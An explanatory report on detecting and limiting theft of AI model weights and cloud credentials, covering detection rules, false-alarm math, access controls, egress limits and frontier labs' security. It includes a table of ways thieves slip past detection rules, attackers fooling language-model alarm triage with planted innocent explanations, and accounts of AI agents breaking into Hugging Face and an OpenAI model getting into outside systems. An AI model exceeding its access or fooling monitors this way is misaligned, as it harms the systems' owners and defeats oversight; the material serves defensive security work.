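The SageMaker rule for model theft raises an alarm if the same identity, from the same address, does all of these things within 24 hours:

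- lists the models
- opens the description of a model
- checks whether a storage bucket keeps old versions of its files
- reads a file.

A second rule also requires a file write, because an attacker who replaces a model typically downloads it first. The third covers the attack on a notebook's start-up configuration. It matches an identity that lists the notebooks, creates a configuration, changes a notebook, and stops and restarts it, again within 24 hours and from one address.

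Combining the steps is sensible because each one happens too often to investigate on its own. But the two SageMaker rules for models depend on file-level events that CloudTrail doesn't record by default. A company could install the rules, see no alarms and wrongly conclude that nobody had accessed its models.

Hawkins's Azure rule for detecting a replaced model combines file reads and writes in the storage logs with workspace records of someone reading a model and a datastore. It matches them by subscription and resource group (a collection of related Azure resources). As Hawkins describes it, the rule doesn't require the same person to have taken all these actions, so one colleague opening a model while another uploads a file might trigger it.

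For MLflow, Hawkins recommends turning on the web server's access log and checking it for the name of X-Force's tool, searches of model versions, and file downloads. Hawkins's instructions are for the Gunicorn web server, so an MLflow installation that uses a different one would need different settings. Checking for the tool's name is useful for spotting a careless attacker, but an attacker can usually change the name the tool gives.

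Hawkins shows the published queries finding X-Force's own simulated attacks. This confirms that the rules can match the attacks they were written for. Hawkins gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, and doesn't report running the rules on a company's normal activity. Small changes to an attack could defeat them:

| What the thief changes | Why the rule misses it | What might still catch it |
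|---|---|---|
| Lists the models on Monday and downloads one on Wednesday | The steps are more than 24 hours apart | A longer period, with more false alarms |
| Lists models as a data scientist, then reads the files with a job's identity | Neither identity completes the pattern | Linking each job to the person who started it |
| Uses a different address for each step | The rule requires one address | Matching on identity alone |
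| Finds the file's location in a notebook | The thief never lists the models | An alarm for any unfamiliar reader of that file |
| Uses software that doesn't check for old versions | One required step is missing | Removing that condition |
| Renames the tool used on MLflow | The search for its name finds nothing | Searching for the requests themselves |

The second row is particularly important because intruders on these platforms often gain permissions by taking over a job's identity. They may change identities just to reach the files, without trying to avoid detection.

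A theft alarm also comes too late to prevent all of the theft, because the rule triggers only after a file has been read. If the model is only a few megabytes, the thief may have all of it before anyone sees the alarm. The company can still stop the thief from taking other models or using the credential elsewhere.

### Why most alarms are false

An invented example shows why even a fairly accurate rule can be hard to use. Suppose a company has 300 users who each work 250 days a year, which makes 75,000 user-days. On one of them, a thief uses a stolen login to copy a model.

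The company installs a rule that always detects such a theft and goes off on only 1% of innocent user-days. Over the year, it produces about 750 false alarms and one true one. The chance that any particular alarm is the theft is

1 / (1 + 750) ≈ 0.13%

The rule is 99% accurate on innocent days, but more than 99.8% of its alarms are false because innocent days far outnumber thefts. Analysts would have to investigate three alarms every working day, and after a few months of finding nothing, they might stop looking carefully.

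Adding a second signal greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the thief connects from a network the employee has never used before, and only 2% of the false alarms involve such a network. If the company investigates only alarms with both signals, it will investigate 15 false alarms and one true one, or about one alarm every three weeks.

This works only if the theft also produces the second signal. A thief who controls the employee's own computer would connect from the usual network, and the company would discard the one true alarm along with 735 false ones. The 2% figure also has to be the share of false alarms that have the second signal, not the share of all user-days. Someone who has just joined a project may both browse the models and connect from somewhere new, so the two signals can occur together innocently more often than their separate rates would suggest.

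The number of false alarms also depends on the number of users. With ten users instead of 300, the first rule would produce about 25 false alarms a year, which a small team could probably check. The rule could therefore be useful at a start-up even if it produced too many alarms to check at a bank.

### Why normal AI workloads look like attacks

Machine-learning systems often do things that would be suspicious in other systems. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstruct an attack from records of Azure's Kubernetes service. A malicious software package got into a container running a model, and 86 seconds later, identity credentials had left the cluster. The attacker did not need to exploit a software flaw or escape from the container.

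Each step in the attack resembled normal work. Machine-learning programs install packages while running, for example when a notebook rebuilds its environment. This happens thousands of times a day across large clusters, and security teams have learned to ignore it. The malicious package then requested credentials from the metadata service, as legitimate workloads do. Sharma and Sedai found that the legitimate and malicious requests had the same address and headers, so a rule that examined only the request couldn't distinguish them.

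They also found that programs loaded model files without scanning them in almost every production system they analysed. Machines with graphics processors often need containers with high privileges, so a rule that flags such containers would also flag ordinary training.

One container can hold credentials for the cluster, the company's software pipeline and Azure's control plane. An analyst who dismisses the package installation as routine may next see three identities in three different logs, with no obvious link between them.

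Sharma and Sedai, who work for Microsoft, don't name a victim or report how often any rule would catch the attack. Their article is good evidence that single events are ambiguous, but weaker evidence about how common these attacks are.

Inactive identities may be an easier target for detection. Microsoft found that 51% of the workload identities it observed in production were completely inactive. An identity that has done nothing for months has no normal activity for an intruder to hide among, so if it suddenly reads a model, an alarm is much more likely to be worth investigating.

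### Watching what happens to credentials

After matching its detection rules to the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

1. A program that processes data or serves web requests starts something unexpected, such as a command line or a download tool.
2. A program collects credentials from environment variables or files.
3. Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way, for instance to read other secrets.
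4. A new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

The second and third outcomes together are probably the most useful for detecting stolen credentials. Reading a credential file may be normal, and so may connecting from a new place, but it is harder to explain why a credential that a program reads at noon is used from a new network ten minutes later. Elastic's rules for AWS cover a long-lived key used from a new address and a token used from several addresses. Another rule covers the first time an identity looks up which AWS account it belongs to, a harmless request that thieves often use to test a key.

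Elastic argues for watching outcomes because an AI agent can try many versions of an attack with little effort. A rule for one command would miss the next version, but the intruder still has to get credentials and use them. Elastic also warns against exempting a whole program from monitoring because it is trusted. Coding agents and data workers often behave in ways that look suspicious, so a company may need to silence some alarms about them. If it silences every alarm, it will also miss an intruder who takes over the program.

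A company could still miss some of these outcomes. A rule about unexpected programs wouldn't have triggered when the Hugging Face agents got their first secrets, because they weren't yet running code there. The first good chance to notice would have been when the agents used those secrets. No log could have recorded a program reading the tokens that the agents later forged, because those tokens didn't exist until the agents forged them.

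A thief may also use a stolen credential on the machine it was taken from. The source address is then normal, so the defender has to notice a change in what the identity does.

Elastic lists some signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating a command that has already succeeded or following an expert attack with a malformed command. The Hugging Face agents also left phrases from the test they were trying to solve. Elastic recommends using such signs only as supporting evidence. A tired human can also repeat a command, and future agents may leave fewer of these signs.

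Elastic built its account from public reports and replayed the attack with made-up data. The replay shows that Elastic has rules for many stages of the attack, but it chose those rules after the attack was public. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage, particularly against agents designed to avoid its rules. It also doesn't give a detection rate or say how many alarms the rules would produce in a normal week.

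### Signals from the model registry

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose three signals of theft by someone with access to the registry:

- a download much larger than a normal request for a model's description
- the unusual promotion of a test model to production, which may make its files easier to take
- a spike in data leaving the company soon after a privileged account reads from the registry.

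The first works only if the registry delivers the model's files. In SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning, the files come from artifact storage, so the company would have to watch for large reads there instead. Copying an adapter or a small model would also produce only a small spike.

To detect replaced models, they recommend an alarm whenever an identity other than the approved build system adds a version or changes a label such as "latest". The software that loads a model should also check that it came from a known build and that its hash matches a trusted list. These signals could be quite reliable in a company that releases every model automatically, since people would rarely have a reason to make changes by hand. In a research team where everyone registers models from notebooks, the alarm would go off constantly. None of these signals would catch an intruder who had taken over the build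 system.

The paper also covers attempts to imitate a model by querying it. It suggests looking for long series of questions that differ by only a word or two, and for sudden bursts of requests. These checks could catch a crude attempt to map a model's behaviour, but a thief who sent varied, realistic questions would be much harder to distinguish from a busy customer.

Zhang and colleagues present their work as a position paper and do not test these recommendations on real or simulated thefts. The recommendations are best read as a list of things to record.

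Decoys can also reduce false alarms. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) places decoy resources where no legitimate user has a reason to go, to catch an intruder who already has working cloud credentials. The bank could register a fake model with an attractive name and raise an alarm if anybody downloads it. Almost none of the bank's ordinary activity would set off that alarm. But the framework assumes that the customer has turned on file-level events in S3, and a thief who knew which model to take might never touch the decoy.

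### Measured detection rates

The X-Force, Microsoft and Elastic work and the registry signals all lack measured detection rates. Two other papers from 2026 give figures, but for cloud attacks in general.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports on a system that scores how unusual a user's behaviour is. The system had a false-positive rate of 6.7%. International travel caused about 38% of the false alarms, automated software pipelines 31%, and maintenance outside working hours 21%. Letting users register trips, scoring pipelines separately and approving maintenance periods in advance reduced the rate to 4.1%.

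Even the lower rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms a year if it applied to every user-day in the invented example. Each correction also gives an intruder something to exploit. For example, pipelines need looser limits because they make so many requests, but a pipeline's identity is often the one that can read the models.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a wider range of detection methods in a simulated company modelled on Google's published systems. The company had 200 people, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. The 26 types of attack included stealing model weights, for example by using a personal job to load a production model. Canale measured how many attacks each method found if analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day.

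Simple rules that examined one event at a time found 73% of the attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. When held to the limit of ten a day, they found none. Rules that combined events, with exceptions for each user's normal behaviour, found 52%. The best method found 71% by adding up weak signals about connected people, devices and programs, giving less weight to common signals. This supports the idea behind X-Force's rules, that several weak signals together are more useful than any one of them. It also suggests that a defender should connect different identities instead of requiring one identity to perform every step.

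Detection was much worse for the ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The tuned rules found 85% of the older types but 22% of the new ones, and the best method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30%. These figures don't separate weight theft from the other attacks, so the rate for weight theft alone could be higher or lower. But the figures are a good reason to distrust any rule tested only on the attack it was written for.

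Some large data thefts also escaped every method that kept within the budget, because they appeared in only one log. Canale then added a record of how much each identity normally read from each table at each hour, and the system found 29 of 39 of these thefts without extra false alarms. The hour mattered because nightly backups also read a lot of data. Canale made this change after seeing which attacks had escaped, so it might not work as well on others.

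Many companies now use language models to sort alarms, as Hugging Face did when it discovered its intrusion. In Canale's tests, models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alarm for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Attackers could make the models miss more attacks by writing an innocent explanation into a field they controlled, such as a claim that an engineering team had approved an urgent repair.

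Limiting which alarms the model could dismiss made it safer. In Canale's recommended system, the riskiest alarms went straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 could dismiss others only when it was very confident. This system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model's dismissals caused it to miss none. In a second set of simulations, it found 57%, and the model's dismissals caused it to miss four attacks. It found only 17% of attacks of the types left out of the tuning.

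These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated company recorded everything and knew which devices and programs belonged to whom. Canale also ran the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks by a red team. Using login records alone, the methods found the red team's activity within the ten-a-day limit only once. A company that has left its cloud's file-level logs off may be closer to the Los Alamos case than to the simulated one.

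## Which controls limit the damage from a stolen credential?

Alarms for model theft tend to go off after a file has left the company, so the company also needs controls that work when nobody has noticed the intruder. These controls can make a stolen credential harder to reuse, limit what it can do, or make it harder to copy the model's weights out of the company.

### Making a credential harder to reuse

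Short lifetimes help most against thieves who find a credential long after somebody left it exposed. An access token saved in a notebook last month is useless today, but a BigML API key from the same notebook may still work because BigML doesn't make its keys expire. Hawkins and Thompson advise BigML's customers to replace their keys frequently. If a customer replaces a key every 30 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average.

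Short token lifetimes do little against a thief who acts within minutes, or one whose code is running on a machine and can keep requesting new tokens. They also make researchers log in more often, and a training run that lasts for weeks will fail partway through unless its software can renew its tokens.

A company can also bind a token to a device. The device holds a private key that is hard to copy, and the service accepts the token only with proof that the sender has that key. A token copied from an engineer's workstation then doesn't work on the thief's computer, although malware running on the workstation can still use it.

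Binding tokens to devices doesn't stop device-code phishing on its own. The attacker's own machine requests the token, so the sign-in system would bind it to that machine. The company would also have to refuse logins from devices it doesn't manage, or turn off device codes. Turning them off would inconvenience data scientists who work on remote machines without a browser.

Restricting a credential to particular networks is simpler. A key stolen from a web server wouldn't work from the thief's own network. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also stole a key to its private network, and a thief with such a key would pass the network check. The restrictions are most likely to cause trouble for contractors, travelling staff and researchers who run some of their jobs on another cloud.

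### Making a credential worth less

A thief can do less with a stolen credential if its role is narrow, however long the credential lasts. Hawkins and Thompson recommend limiting each Vertex AI user to the components their job requires and each service account to a specific pipeline.

After Unit 42 took over the default identity of Google's AI agents, Google recommended "bring your own service account". The customer creates a service account for one agent, grants it only the permissions that agent needs, and selects it in place of the default service agent. If the bank gave its customer-service agent an account that could read only a bucket of help articles, someone who stole the agent's token could read those articles but not the project's other files.

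The default service agent remains available after a customer creates a custom account. A thief who can start a workload may be able to leave out the custom account and get the default one, so the customer also has to control who can start workloads. The custom account limits the damage only if its permissions are narrow, which means somebody has to work out what each job needs. If they leave something out, the job fails and a researcher has to wait for an administrator to fix it. Granting a broad role is a quick way to avoid these delays, but it removes the protection the custom account was meant to provide.

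Instead of using one broad role for everything, as many AWS customers do, the bank could divide the work like this:

| Identity | What it may do | What a thief who takes it still can't do with it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist's login | Submit training jobs and see their results | Open the payment records or the finished models |
| Training job | Read the payment records and write new models to a temporary folder | Read or replace the finished models |
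| Release program | Copy an approved model to the storage for finished models | Read the payment records |
| Serving endpoint | Read the one model it serves | Read the payment records, open other models or replace any model |

A tampered training job could no longer overwrite the model that handles live payments. But a thief with the data scientist's login could still submit a job that reads the payment records and sends them elsewhere. The bank could require a colleague to review code before it runs on real records. That would catch a crude theft but slow down every experiment, so the bank might let people experiment freely on artificial records and review only the jobs that use real ones.

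Narrow permissions matter for inference keys too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had this access for several weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data, but a key that worked only with the contractors' assigned models would have prevented much of the misuse.

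### Limiting what a key can spend

Microsoft advises companies with an AI gateway to give each team its own key with a spending limit, instead of having teams share a master key. The gateway adds up the cost of each key's requests and refuses further requests once the key reaches its limit. If the limit is $200 a day, a thief who steals one team's key can spend only that much each day, compared with the $100,000 or more that Google found in its worst cases.

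The limit applies only to requests that pass through the gateway. In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker took the model providers' keys from the gateway, and anyone with those keys can send requests directly to the providers. Microsoft therefore also recommends keeping the keys in a managed secret store rather than in environment variables. A company should also set a limit at the provider, if the provider offers one, and make sure that the identities that run models can't raise it.

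Spending limits can interrupt legitimate work. A researcher may hit one halfway through a large evaluation, and a thief who uses up the day's budget leaves the team without the model until the next day. A daily limit would also still let a thief collect answers over many days to train an imitation of the model. For most teams, a day without the model is probably better than a bill that could bankrupt the company, but a hospital or bank that depends on the model for live decisions may need a higher limit and an early warning.

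### Keeping the weights inside the network

Hawkins and Thompson advise Vertex AI customers to remove external addresses from their machines and turn on VPC Service Controls, Google's service perimeter. A machine without an external address is harder for outsiders to connect to, though it may still be able to send data out through a shared gateway.

An administrator can protect cloud services by drawing a service perimeter around one or more projects. Storage inside the perimeter rejects requests from outside, even with a valid token for an account with the right role. The perimeter can also stop an identity inside it from copying files to a bucket outside. These restrictions would stop a thief who exports a model to their own cloud account or uses a stolen token from home. They might not stop one who sends requests through an engineer's workstation, because the perimeter probably has to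 accept requests from the company's own network.

An intruder whose code already runs inside still has to send the files out. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved services, and inspecting the ones that remain. It also recommends monitoring DNS lookups, because attackers can hide data in the domain names they look up. Blocking one program isn't enough, since the malware in the LiteLLM case tried three ways to send the stolen secrets in case some failed.

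In Microsoft's Kestra case, the intruder's software saved what it collected in Kestra's own storage for workflow data. An attacker who could still reach Kestra from the internet might have been able to fetch the data without the server opening a suspicious connection. Intruders can also send stolen files to approved websites. If a company allows connections to Hugging Face so researchers can download models, an intruder may be able to upload files to an account there.

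These restrictions are probably the most irritating for researchers, who constantly install packages and download public models. Downloads from a new source fail until an administrator approves it. Keeping an internal copy of the common packages and models reduces the delay and lets the company scan the files before anyone uses them, but somebody has to keep the copy up to date.

### How much time an outbound limit buys

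A company can also limit how fast data leaves. The minimum time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. Copying it takes at least 19 minutes or so at 1 Gbit/s (a billion bits a second), and about 31 hours at 10 Mbit/s.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
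|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Ten million payment records, 200 bytes each | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |

The slower limit gives a company a day to notice the theft of a large model, but it does almost nothing to protect an adapter, which takes 80 seconds to steal, and little to protect the payment records. The bank's fraud model may be even smaller, so the bank would have to rely on other controls.

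Even for a large model, the limit only delays the thief. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 63 hours, long enough to copy the 140 GB model twice at 10 Mbit/s. For one copy to take the whole weekend, the limit would have to be just under 5 Mbit/s. A thief can also compress the model first, usually with some loss of quality, or send it so slowly that the traffic doesn't stand out. The company therefore needs an alarm for the total amount sent over days or weeks, as well as for sudden bursts.

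The limit has to cover all the machines together. If each machine had its own limit of 10 Mbit/s, an intruder with 100 machines could send a different part of the model from each and finish in 19 minutes. The limit also has to cover every route to the weights. Restricting outbound traffic from the training cluster achieves nothing if a thief with a token can download the same files directly from cloud storage.

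A low limit on outbound bandwidth can be practical for language models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. At about four bytes per token, 10 Mbit/s could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second. Images and video need much more bandwidth. Researchers who want to move a model to another cloud or share a dataset would need an exception, which a thief could also use.

### What the frontier developers do

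In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, which has become the usual way to compare AI companies. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal groups without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against hackers who work for governments.

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and published a report on more than 100 new security controls. The most relevant to stolen credentials is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. This makes one stolen login much less likely to expose the weights, although an intruder might take over an approved session, and a busy colleague might approve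 requests without reading them. People presumably can't approve every access by the software that runs the models, so its identities need other protection.

Anthropic also introduced limits on outbound data, which it described as more experimental than its other controls. In a companion announcement, it said it expected eventually to make them low enough that stealing a model without detection would be very difficult. Setting up the limits had also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection.

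On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that don't need direct access to the weights, and to set out fake weights as decoys. Using the tools could take researchers less time than getting repeated approvals, as long as the tools do what they need.

The ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and some employees, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic widened that exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it adopted the standard. The standard still covers an outside criminal who steals such an employee's login, even though the criminal gets the same access as the employee.

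OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 while developing its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. Encryption keeps someone who copies the stored files without the key from reading them, but it doesn't stop a thief whose stolen identity has permission to decrypt them. OpenAI was mainly concerned with what its models might do, but many of these restrictions would also hinder a human intruder.

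eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Few companies would delay their most important project for security, but OpenAI did so just after one of its models had gotten into outside systems.

It isn't clear how well these controls work. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

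Level 3 security should stop criminals, so it matters whether the companies are at that level or just below it. Faisal concludes that their security is good enough to stop criminals, but this doesn't follow if they are below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it.

Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or more so, according to Faisal. It added that no other frontier developer met the bar. Its latest policies name RAND's level 4 and recommend that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them,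 because it could otherwise fall behind. That risk is real, but the policy leaves the weights less protected than Anthropic thinks they should be.

### What to do after a suspected theft

Judging by the intrusions described so far, a sensible order of response would be:

1. Move the discussion to a channel the intruder can't read. The agents at Hugging Face got into the company's messaging platform.
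2. Save the existing logs and copies of the affected machines, and turn on any file-level logs that were off.
3. Slow the loss. Block large transfers, remove access to the most valuable models and lower the spending limits.
4. Find everything the intruder could have taken or added, including other keys, new secrets on applications, trust relationships, login keys and running jobs. Warn customers and suppliers as soon as their credentials seem to be at risk.
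5. Remove the intruder's code and revoke all the affected credentials together, along with the sessions and tokens that came from them.
6. Issue new credentials, but only to machines that the company has rebuilt or checked.
7. Check that models and scripts match trusted copies before running them again, and watch for anyone trying to use the old credentials.

The company may need outside help with the fourth step. Early in its response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what its models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026).

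Revoking one credential too early can warn an intruder who has several. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker had the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and its database login, and used that login to collect the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They had also added their own login key to the server. If the company had replaced only the providers' keys, the attacker could have stolen the new ones, or deleted evidence and hurried to copy whatever was left.

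In Microsoft's RAGFlow case, the attacker had altered the software to send them a copy of any model provider's key that somebody entered. The change loaded again each time the service restarted. An administrator who reacted to a strange bill by revoking the old key and entering a new one would have given the attacker the new key within seconds.

Waiting too long to respond can be worse. Without a limit on outbound transfers, an attacker can copy a large model before responders have arranged a meeting, and an LLMjacker may be running up charges of thousands of dollars an hour. Even a leaked credential that shows no sign of misuse can be used in an attack months later, as LiteLLM's unrevoked master key was.

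If a thief is copying weights or running up a bill, the company should cut off the credential immediately, even if this warns the thief. It should do the same for a single leaked key if there is no sign of a wider intrusion. Anthropic contained the contractors' misuse of its API key within 90 minutes of learning about it. Delay makes sense only when the intruder seems to have several ways in and isn't doing urgent harm, and then probably for hours rather than days. Meanwhile, the company can quietly restrict access to the models and data that matter most.

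None of these controls can recover stolen weights. If a thief has copied the fraud model, the bank should assume that some fraudulent payments will now pass, retrain the model with different inputs if it can, and have people check more of the payments that the model only just approves.
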